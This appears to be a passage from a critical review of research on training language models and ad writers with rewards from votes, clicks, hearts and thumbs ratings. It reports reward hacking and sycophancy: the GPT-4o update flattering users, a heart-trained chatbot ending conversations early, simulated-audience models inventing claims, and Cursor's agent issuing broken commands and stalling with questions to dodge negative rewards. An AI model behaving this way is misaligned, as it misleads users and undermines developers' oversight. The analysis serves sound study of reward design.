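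Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users whether or not they are right, fell substantially in the Falcon models. It rose slightly in Llama and stayed near zero in Pythia, and the overall change after chat training was not statistically significant. One possible reason for the fall in Falcon is that most votes on a Reddit reply come from onlookers, so flattering the person who wrote the parent comment gains few votes. In the released assistant discussed in the next section, users rated answers to their own messages, and sycophancy increased.

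### Did the votes make the models less truthful?

KARMA measured factuality with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Scores fell in nine of the twelve comparisons, although the abstract says that factuality fell in all conditions. All six models did worse after training on chat prompts. After training on Reddit, the Falcon and Llama models did worse and the three Pythia models did better.

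Scott and Roberts argue that the decline comes from the reward itself, because it appeared even in models that had never been trained on Reddit text. They think it unlikely that PPO caused the decline by making the models lose knowledge, because scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by no more than 0.010 after chat training.

That argument is plausible but incomplete, because they didn't train the same models on the same chat prompts with a reward unrelated to votes. Such a run would show whether PPO lowers TruthfulQA scores regardless of the reward. It would be especially useful because the scores changed so much despite a strict KL penalty, which suggests that the training was unstable or that the penalty did not work in the standard way.

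The improvement in the Pythia models is also doubtful. After Reddit training, the 70-million-parameter model scored −5.435 on TruthfulQA and the 1-billion-parameter model scored −5.436, although they had started almost six points apart. Their scores for stereotypical bias (−0.321) and sycophancy (0.003) were identical. Both models may have collapsed into similar output, or the published results may contain an error. In either case, the higher TruthfulQA scores would not be good evidence that the models had become more truthful.

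*Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback* (Scott and Roberts, 2026), a companion paper to *KARMA*, reports in its abstract better humour and engagement, with changes in toxicity and bias "consistent with the training signal". However, Scott and Roberts say in *KARMA* that the companion paper has no empirical evaluation.

### A more accurate reward model, a worse policy

Scott and Roberts also fitted a reward model that received the subreddit's name and the time of posting. These inputs raised its AUC from 0.750 to 0.772, but they report that it trained worse policies. They explain this as *shortcut learning*, in which a model relies on easy cues instead of learning what its designers intended. The community and the hour help predict a comment's score, but they don't indicate whether the reply suits the conversation.

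This fits the earlier argument that a model can become more accurate by learning more about circumstances, without getting better at judging wording. But the experiment is weak evidence for that argument because it covers only two small models trained on chat prompts.

| Model | Measure | Before training | Text-only reward | Reward with subreddit and time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | Humour | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.491 |
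| Falcon 1B | Toxicity | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.100 |
| Falcon 1B | Sycophancy | 0.482 | 0.383 | 0.593 |
| Pythia 1B | Humour | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.499 |
| Pythia 1B | Toxicity | 0.071 | 0.053 | −0.018 |
| Pythia 1B | Sycophancy | −0.002 | −0.012 | −0.015 |

Falcon clearly did worse with the extra information. Pythia's humour score barely changed, and its toxicity and sycophancy scores improved. Pythia's negative toxicity score may be a misprint, since every other toxicity score in the paper is positive. Without that score, Pythia's results on these measures are almost the same under both rewards.

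Falcon's result has another possible explanation. Chat prompts have no subreddit or posting time, so the reward model had to work either without these inputs or with invented values. It may have failed because the inputs were unlike those it was fitted on, rather than because it had learned the wrong thing about Reddit.

The experiment therefore doesn't rule out the approach suggested earlier for Corbitt's predictor, which is to include such information when fitting the reward model and hold it constant while the policy generates text. A fair test would train policies on Reddit prompts, assign every draft the subreddit and time of its thread, and compare these policies with ones trained on the text-only reward.

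### Citations as a form of approval

Citing a paper is also a kind of approval. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations to train a model that proposes research ideas. They collected 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper in each pair cited significantly more than the other. A judge model then learned to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts.

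The judge with 4 billion parameters chose correctly in 77.3 per cent of test pairs, and the one with 30 billion did so in 82.7 per cent. A correct choice counted only if the judge made it with the papers in both orders. On papers published after the training period, accuracy was 80.9 per cent for the smaller judge and 83.1 per cent for the larger. Training also improved accuracy on pairs matched by author and institution, and on pairs matched by topic, so the judge had probably learned more than which people and subjects attract citations. Few vote predictors have undergone such checks.

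The smaller judge then supplied the reward for a policy that reads a paper and proposes a follow-up. For each paper, the policy writes G ideas and the judge compares every pair. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\ne i}s(o_i,o_j).$$

Here s is 1 if idea i beats idea j and 0 otherwise. In a group of eight, an idea that wins six of its seven comparisons receives a reward of 0.86. A popular topic can't raise every idea's reward, because each win for one idea is a loss for another. For the same reason, the reward doesn't show whether the whole group is poor.

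Three large language models then judged ideas for 200 papers not used in training. By majority vote, they preferred the trained 30-billion-parameter policy's ideas to those of its original version 81.5 per cent of the time, and a trained 4-billion-parameter policy's ideas to those of its original version 76.5 per cent of the time.

Citations seem to account for only the smaller part of this gain. When the team used an ordinary language model without citation training as the judge, the larger policy still beat its original version 73.0 per cent of the time. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 percentage points, or 12.5 points when the policy worked from papers published later.

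The three evaluators also give no direct evidence about future citations. They may share the judge's bias toward certain phrases or ambitious claims, and Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that nobody carried out the proposed research. Distribution shift makes this more serious, because the judge was trained on abstracts of finished papers, which had results, but it scores abstracts of studies that nobody has done. It could therefore score an impressive promise as highly as an impressive result.

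### Competing for a simulated audience

In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), the approval came from language models simulating members of the public. A Qwen model and a Llama model, each with about 8 billion parameters, wrote sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. Both had instructions to stay faithful to the source.

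For each source, a model wrote two messages and 20 simulated people chose between them. GPT-4o mini simulated all 20 using short biographies, some of them for film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou fine-tuned the writing model on the messages that won a majority, using 1,024 sources for each task. In a second method, called text feedback, the writing model also learned to predict the audience's comments on the messages.

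The table shows the text-feedback results on new sources. GPT-4o flagged sales pitches that it classified as deceptive or unfair. For the other two tasks, it flagged messages with numbers or quantitative claims that were not in the source.

| Task | Model | Win rate against original model | Flagged before | Flagged after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
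| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases. In one sales pitch, the trained model said that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In a post about a bombing, it changed "at least 78" deaths to 80. The simulated shoppers and readers saw only the competing messages, so they couldn't check such details against a source.

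The paper's best-known figure, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, comes from Qwen, whose rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 per cent, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. Llama's rate on the same task fell by 28.9 per cent. The abstract also combines figures from different runs, pairing Llama's 4.9 per cent gain in votes with a 22.3 per cent rise in election disinformation from a Qwen run that gained only 2.4 points.

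Audience preference may not explain the whole increase. If 1.66 per cent of messages contain an invented number, 3.3 per cent of pairs contain at least one such message. An audience choosing between two messages could not raise the rate above that limit, even if it always chose a message with an invented number. Qwen reached 4.79 per cent, so fine-tuning probably changed its writing in other ways too, although chance could account for some of the difference.

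The sales results are consistent with this. When El and Zou trained Qwen only on the winning pitches, its win rate rose by 0.08 points, but the share of pitches that were flagged rose from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent, or from about 9 pitches to 15. Fine-tuning another copy on randomly chosen pitches would have shown how much of these changes came from the audience.

Results for election disinformation also depended on the type of audience. With a second audience, described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, disinformation did not change on average. Deceptive sales pitches and populist campaign language increased for both models, with both training methods and both audiences, though some of the increases in deceptive pitches were small compared with the variation between repeated checks.

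### How a simulated audience differs from a vote count

A simulated audience avoids several problems with vote archives. The two messages describe the same product, candidate or event, and all 20 simulated people see both. Posting time, the author's reputation and early votes can't affect the result.

But the reward is based on GPT-4o mini's guesses about what a described person would choose, whereas a reward model fitted to an archive learns from real votes. The 20 simulated people share one model's weaknesses, so they are much less independent than 20 forum readers. Like a fitted reward model, they also have no memory of earlier posts, so the generator isn't penalized for repeating a trick.

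El and Zou tested whether the gain in approval carried over to real people. They showed 38 participants pairs of product descriptions for 49 products, with one description in each pair written by Llama before text-feedback training and the other after. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2 per cent, compared with 55.9 per cent in simulation. The significance test treated every choice as independent, although each person answered up to 25 questions, so the result is less certain than the reported p-value suggests.

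The participants chose the description that would make them more likely to buy. They couldn't use the product or find out that a claim was false. El and Zou note that real users may know more than the simulated audience and punish invented details. On a forum, better-informed readers might also post corrections that change how others vote.

### Asking for a high score instead

A simpler method needs no reward model or reinforcement learning. Developers add each post's score to its text, fine-tune a language model on all the posts, and then ask for a new post with a high score. If the model learns the archive perfectly, asking for at least t votes gives

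$$p(y\mid x,\,v\ge t)=p(y\mid x)\,\frac{P(v\ge t\mid x,y)}{P(v\ge t\mid x)} .$$

The probability in the numerator can't exceed 1, so if one post in 1,000 reaches the requested score, no text can become more than 1,000 times as likely as it was in the archive. The KL divergence from the archive therefore can't exceed log 1,000, or 6.9. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty has no such limit. The model also stays closer to what people wrote, so a title unrelated to its article should remain rare.

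However, asking for a very high score favours risky texts. In the earlier comparison, a model asked for 400 votes would always choose the text that got 400 one time in ten over the text that reliably got 20. The method also learns any misleading link between wording and votes in the archive, as a reward model does.

There is little evidence on how well rewards learned from votes work for training text generators. In a 2023 Stanford student project, *Engagement-based response generation for open-domain dialogue*, Peña and Nam fine-tuned GPT-2 on Reddit comments labelled with scores from the upvote predictor DialogRPT. Their best model's replies scored on average 15 per cent higher than people's comments. But DialogRPT also scored the replies, so the result may partly reflect its errors. Some replies were nonsensical, and others contained hate speech.

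Peña and Nam got better results by training only on high-scoring comments than by training on all of them and asking for a high score. Snell and colleagues found the opposite in a different task, where a model asked questions to identify a picture and lost points for questions with yes-or-no answers. Asking for the maximum score of 0 produced an average of −6.70, which was far below the requested score but better than the −7.48 from training on only the best examples. ILQL did better than both, with an average of −5.57.

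The blog post *Trajectory-Conditioned SFT for writing Reddit Posts really well* tried the method on Reddit posts with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. It includes sample texts but no measurements, and the samples reveal a problem with the archive. When prompted for a post about headaches with a score of 100, the model ended it with an "Edit" saying that the writer was now in the emergency room. When prompted for a post introducing a health app with a score of 10, the model wrote one that included thanks for comments nobody had made and a description of changes based on the commenters' advice.

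Reddit authors often add such updates because a post has attracted attention. In the archived text, the updates seem to have helped win the votes, although the votes came first. A reward model fitted to the same text could make the same mistake and give a new post a higher score if it includes thanks to readers before anyone has voted.

The app posts also made different medical claims. The post with a requested score of 1 warned readers not to use it for medical advice or diagnosis. The post with a requested score of 1,000 omitted the warning and said the app gives medical advice "like a doctor". There was only one sample at each score, so the difference could be due to chance. Generating several hundred posts at each score and comparing their claims with the supplied facts would show whether asking for more votes produces more false statements.

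## Field trials and deployed systems

A company with a large audience can test a text generator by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with the rest. Most published trials come from advertising, where platforms record every click, and from chatbots with buttons for approving an answer. Most of these trials trained the generator against a reward model fitted to clicks or reactions, and none used forum upvotes. The designers usually wanted sales or useful answers, but the trials mostly measured clicks and reactions.

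### An early ad writer at Bing

Microsoft put one of the first such systems into production on its search engine, Bing. *Reinforcing Pretrained Models for Generating Attractive Text Advertisements* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2021) describes a language model that reads a product's web page and writes an ad for it. The researchers fine-tuned the model on six million human-written ads, then trained it by reinforcement learning against a model that predicts clicks.

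The team fitted the click model to 207 million cases in which a user saw an ad and either clicked it or didn't. The model also received each ad's position on the page, which the team set to first when scoring drafts. The model reached an AUC of 0.832 on new cases, but that figure comes from ads for different products in different positions, not from different wordings for one product.

Wang and colleagues foresaw two ways a policy might exploit the click model. It might string together attractive fragments into text that no person would write, which the model could badly overrate because it had learned only from human ads. It might also write a normal ad promising "free shipping" that the seller did not offer.

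The team added two terms to the reward. One gave the policy a bonus for each token that matched the human ad for the same page, which kept its writing close to the text the click model had learned from. The other penalized certain phrases that lacked support. To choose the phrases, the team took the most frequent words and word pairs in the ads, estimated how much each raised the click model's score, and examined the strongest by hand. The policy received the full penalty for using "lowest price", "best" or any word containing a number unless it appeared on the product page. For words such as "official" and "luxury", the penalty was a third as large and applied only if the word appeared in neither the product page nor the human ad.

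The table compares versions that did not see the user's search.

| Training | Predicted click rate | Ads breaking a phrase rule | Fluency (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human ads | 0.290 | 7.42% | −3.319 |
| Reinforcement learning, no phrase rules | 0.357 | 84.00% | −3.113 |
| Reinforcement learning with phrase rules | 0.312 | 0.49% | −3.305 |

Without the rules, almost every ad contained words like "official" and "free". These ads also had the best fluency score, so a check for natural English would have favoured them. Adding the rules removed two-thirds of the predicted gain in clicks. (The predicted rates are far above real ones because the team discarded most of the cases without a click before fitting the model.)

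A list of phrases catches only the problems its makers thought of. In one of the paper's examples, a user searched for "bank america vet practice loans" and the policy wrote a title beginning "Bank of America Veterinary Loans", although the product page belonged to a company called 1st Med Financial. The version that Bing deployed didn't see searches, so it could not copy names from them. Trained judges compared that version's ads with the advertisers' pages and found 94.8 per cent of the ads accurate, against 93.4 per cent after fine-tuning alone.

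In the live test, Bing added the policy's ads to its existing pool of candidates, and another click predictor chose among them. Over 8.8 days, with more than 3.5 million page views for each version, the larger pool raised clicks per results page by 1.31 per cent and revenue by 1.68 per cent. Some of this gain may have come simply from having more candidates. The results don't include purchases or complaints.

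### AdLlama

Meta has run a much larger trial of the method. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a 7-billion-parameter model that suggests several rewrites of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can accept, edit or ignore the suggestions, and can run up to five versions of an ad.

Jiang and colleagues had data that forums lack, because many advertisers had tried several texts of their own for one ad while keeping the picture, title and target audience the same. The team took texts with at least 2,000 views, paired those from the same ad, and marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as the winner. This gave about 7 million pairs. The comparison is imperfect because Facebook's software shifts views towards texts that do well, so the two texts in a pair may have reached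 somewhat different people.

The team also trained a pointwise model to predict each text's click-through rate. It was worse at ordering similar texts, though they give no figures for the difference. They considered correct ordering more important than accurate rates. The pairwise model, fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, picked the winner in about 57 per cent of new pairs.

That is only slightly better than guessing, but part of the shortfall comes from noise in the clicks. Suppose two texts have true click-through rates of 3.1 and 3.3 per cent, and each gets 2,000 views. The better text will have the higher measured rate only about 64 per cent of the time, so even a perfect model would agree with the labels on only that share of such pairs. More views would make the labels more reliable.

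The team then used PPO to train the policy on the standard objective, minus a penalty for each token because the policy tended to write texts that were too long. The reward still kept rising after quality had begun to fall, and the policy started to produce irrelevant or repetitive text. To choose a version from before the decline, the team tracked scores from a second reward model, fitted to different data, and asked people to compare a small number of texts. The second model had a similar role to the gold model in laboratory experiments, but it had also learned from clicks, so it could share the first model's biases.

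The trial ran for ten weeks, from 16 February to 25 April 2024, with 34,849 advertisers in the United States. Meta randomly gave each of them either AdLlama or a model of the same size trained to imitate curated rewrites by contractors and a larger language model. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate of about 3.3 per cent, compared with 3.1 per cent for the others, a relative increase of 6.7 per cent (p = 0.0296). The standard error gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 13 per cent for this increase. Without statistical adjustment, the rates across all views were 3.44 per cent with AdLlama and 3.04 per cent with the other model, a relative difference of 13 per cent. The trial is therefore good evidence that clicks rose, but the size of the increase is uncertain.

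Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 per cent more ad variations (19.9 on average, compared with 16.8), although they created no more ads. Jiang and colleagues take this as a sign that advertisers liked the suggestions better. It also makes the click result harder to interpret, because Facebook favours the best-performing version of each ad, and having more versions to choose from could raise clicks even if the average text was no better. Advertisers could also reject the policy's worst texts, a safeguard that would be missing if the generator posted its texts automatically.

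Jiang and colleagues used the click-through rate as a proxy for purchases because purchases are rarer and therefore noisier. If one click in 50 led to a purchase, detecting the same percentage change in purchases would take about 50 times as many views. But more clicks do not always mean more sales, because an enticing text can attract people who won't buy. If purchases per click had fallen by 6.3 per cent, the extra clicks would have brought no extra sales. The trial also did not measure whether the texts were accurate or what Facebook's users thought of them.

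### Rewarding predicted sales

Baidu, the Chinese search company, uses a reward closer to what advertisers want. In *RELATE*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) fitted a model to predict the chance that someone who sees an ad will click it and then convert, meaning buy the product or take another action the advertiser wants. They used its predictions to train an 8-billion-parameter policy with GRPO. Other rewards covered length and format, variety, and what they call semantic quality, which includes correctness, relevance and compliance with advertising rules. The variety reward penalized the policy for using phrases that had become common in its output.

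The team added the rewards one at a time and measured the results after 150 training steps.

| Rewards used | Predicted conversion rate | Variety | Semantic quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length and format | 0.128% | 0.478 | 0.881 |
| Conversion added | 0.450% | 0.211 | 0.658 |
| Variety added | 0.320% | 0.894 | 0.621 |
| Semantic quality added | 0.184% | 0.923 | 0.935 |
| All rewards, some penalties on individual tokens | 0.203% | 0.965 | 0.939 |

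The conversion reward more than tripled predicted conversions, but the ads became repetitive, less correct, less relevant and less compliant. Correcting this removed 77 per cent of the predicted gain. Some of that gain may never have been real, since the predictor could have overrated the repetitive ads. In the Bing experiment, too, most of the predicted gain came from ads the team did not want.

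In live use, the final system raised the conversion rate by 9.19 per cent over Baidu's older ad writer. A model fine-tuned on successful ads, without reinforcement learning, had already raised it by 5.25 per cent. If both figures use the same baseline, reinforcement learning added about 3.7 per cent over the fine-tuned model. The Baidu team don't give the size or length of the test, so the precision of these figures is unknown. The conversion rate also doesn't measure buyers' satisfaction with what they bought.

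### Letting the audience make the final choice

A predictor can also guide writing without making the final decision. Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) report three tests of this approach at Meta in *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*. They fitted a ranking model to past experiments that had shown different ads to randomly chosen people. A language model then wrote five versions of a human text, the ranking model ordered them, and the language model used that order to write five more. The researchers did not change the language model's weights. After human review, the best candidates went to real recipients.

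The largest test compared 40 AI-written promotional emails with 10 written by people, using 5.1 million recipients. The best AI email had a 45.1 per cent higher open rate than the best human one, but the ranking model had ranked it only 19th. The email the model ranked first finished 43rd out of 50, and sending it to everyone would have produced a worse result than the average human email. Of the six AI emails that beat the best human one, none was in the model's top 10, but five were in its top 30.

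The 45.1 per cent figure also reflects the larger number of AI emails. If both groups had followed the same normal distribution, the best of 40 would have averaged 0.62 standard deviations above the best of 10. At most 20 of the 40 AI emails beat the human average, so the typical AI email was probably no better than the typical human one, and the advantage came from producing many emails and testing them on real people. In two smaller tests, the best AI text beat the best human text by 36.2 and 46.7 per cent.

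Lee, Samson and colleagues also found over-optimisation in the rewriting step. When they scored the rewrites with a second ranking model fitted to separate experiments, the average gain was 0.355 after one round, 0.221 after two and 0.160 after three. The model guiding the rewriting scored the second round slightly above the first, so its scores would not have revealed the decline. The team used one round in the live system.

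Testing emails on real recipients can correct the predictor's mistakes, at least on the measure used. But people decide whether to open an email before reading it, so the open rate doesn't measure whether the email delivered what it promised. The team did not report purchases.

### Hearts as a reward

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can add a heart to a response they like. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes using predicted hearts as one of several rewards. Only about 0.1 per cent of responses receive a heart, so the team built a set of a million examples in which 10 per cent had one. They fitted a reward model to estimate the probability of a heart from the conversation and the response.

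The reward model was trained pointwise, on single responses, because users don't see two responses to the same message and choose between them. To check how much accuracy this lost, the team took a public set of paired comparisons, kept one response from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A model fitted to these single responses was only about 3 per cent less accurate at comparing responses than one fitted to the pairs. But this test used commissioned judgements, which are free of many of the differences in circumstances that affect whether users give a heart.

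Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with a KL penalty. All three versions were rewarded for helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. They differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Measure | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
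|---|---|---|---|
| Average predicted-heart score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Change in real hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in offline tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The largest gain is about 280 extra hearts per million responses. The 9.7 per cent gain is less certain (p = 0.034), especially because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one user may send many.

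The reward model's predictions had earlier shown a correlation of 0.95 with changes in real hearts across ten versions of the chatbot. None of those versions had been trained directly for hearts, so the predictions might have become less accurate under such training. Here they mostly held: the predicted score rose by 18 and 33 per cent, and real hearts by 10 and 28 per cent. If real hearts were the true objective, training had not yet gone too far. But in the version with the most hearts, helpfulness fell by 16 per cent, as scored by another reward model.

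That version also learned to say goodbye and end conversations early. Users often add a heart at the end of a conversation, so responses containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, and the reward model learned this association. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the policy said goodbye each time. Both versions trained for hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

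Goodbyes can explain only a small part of the gain. The share of responses containing "bye" rose by about 2 percentage points, so even if the word doubled the chance of a heart, it would add only about 2 of the 28 per cent. The tone changed more generally, with responses becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

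Han and colleagues noticed that their reward model was poor at telling factual responses from non-factual ones, and thought it suitable only for improving tone or style. It also tended to score valid refusals too low, because users rarely reward a refusal. To address the repeated goodbyes, they suggest optimising hearts only when a response also scores highly for helpfulness, because in a weighted sum hearts can compensate for an unhelpful answer.

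### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

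The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse.

Adding a reward for predicted thumbs-up ratings can make training encourage flattery, even if the primary reward penalizes flattery and has the larger weight. Suppose the primary reward takes one point off a flattering answer and the added reward gives it two. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, flattery lowers the total by 0.4. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, it raises the total by 0.2. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

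The GPT-4o update also changed how the model used memory and added more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial separately, but that together they may have contributed to sycophancy. Thumbs ratings may not have been new to training. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI described them as one of the signals it uses to teach its models and said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The Decoder reports that the March version, which OpenAI restored, had problems with sycophancy too.

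Before OpenAI released the update, its offline evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users in a randomised test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' response and later called that decision wrong. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* cites four employees who said users were more likely to return daily to this version. It also reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model too eager to prolong conversations and validate users.

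The randomised test was a weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the added reward. A policy trained to earn users' approval should do well in a comparison based on that approval, whether or not its answers are good for users. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy before a release, and that behaviour problems can block a launch even when user tests look good.

### Randomised trials and incident accounts

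The AdLlama trial assigned generators at random, so it gives strong evidence that offering the new tool raised clicks over ten weeks. It gives no evidence about outcomes that were not recorded, such as misleading claims or readers' trust in later ads. The companies that built these systems also ran the trials and decided what to publish. They have less reason to publish failed trials, so the average effect of such systems may be smaller than the published figures.

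Incident accounts can reveal harms that a trial's designers did not think to measure. But in the GPT-4o case, several changes took effect together and the public evidence comes from OpenAI and its employees, so it is not enough to determine how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs ratings. A direct test would train two models that differ only in whether they use the thumbs reward, and compare how often they endorsed false or harmful statements. OpenAI's two statements do not mention such a comparison.

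Meta's experiment with hearts comes closest to this design, because the three versions differed only in the weight on one reward. It is therefore good evidence that the heart reward caused both the extra hearts and the repeated goodbyes. The fall in helpfulness is less certain, because another reward model, not users, measured it. The goodbyes were easy to count, but detecting a subtler harm, such as encouraging a bad decision, would require reading many conversations and perhaps following users over time.

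### The case for and against engagement rewards

Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not want what ordinary users want. They say a chatbot should bring "utility, delight, and trust" to the people who talk to it, so its training should use their reactions. In their data on new users, a rate of heart reactions 10 percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, while more thumbs-down ratings were associated with lower odds. This correlation suggests that hearts reflect more than a passing mood, though people may also return to a chatbot that does them little good.

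Jiang and colleagues similarly argue that an ad's click-through rate is less noisy than the opinions of a few annotators, because thousands of people may see each ad. They also argue that better automatic writing helps small businesses that can't afford marketing staff, and that the same method could improve teaching materials or public information about vaccination. OpenAI still regards thumbs ratings as often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

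People usually approve of a response before they know its consequences. Someone who receives confident but bad advice may add a heart reaction immediately and discover the mistake weeks later. Flattery is especially hard to detect from hearts because the person it misleads is also the one giving the rating. Only a small minority of people give hearts. When one response in 1,000 receives a heart, the reward model learns mainly from the kinds of conversation in which people give them, yet the policy may use the resulting style in all its conversations.

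More clicks and daily visits may also increase a company's revenue even when they don't help the user. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's management approved the GPT-4o update to prioritise engagement, despite the tone team's warning. OpenAI says it based the decision on positive signals from users. Both may be describing the same test results, since a return visit can count as engagement or as a sign that the user found the product valuable.

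Some kinds of user behaviour are better evidence of benefit than a click or a heart. Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, improves its coding agent, Composer, with rewards based on how people use it. In a randomised test of version 1.5, the agent's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, and users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Keeping an edit is a fairly good sign that it was useful, because programmers usually remove edits they find faulty.

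Even so, Composer learned to exploit these rewards, according to daily.dev's summary of Cursor's 2026 post. It issued broken commands to its tools to avoid negative rewards, and put off making edits by asking unnecessary questions, which left users with no edit to reject. Cursor releases a new version as often as every five hours, which lets it correct such behavior quickly but leaves little time to find out whether the code causes problems months later.
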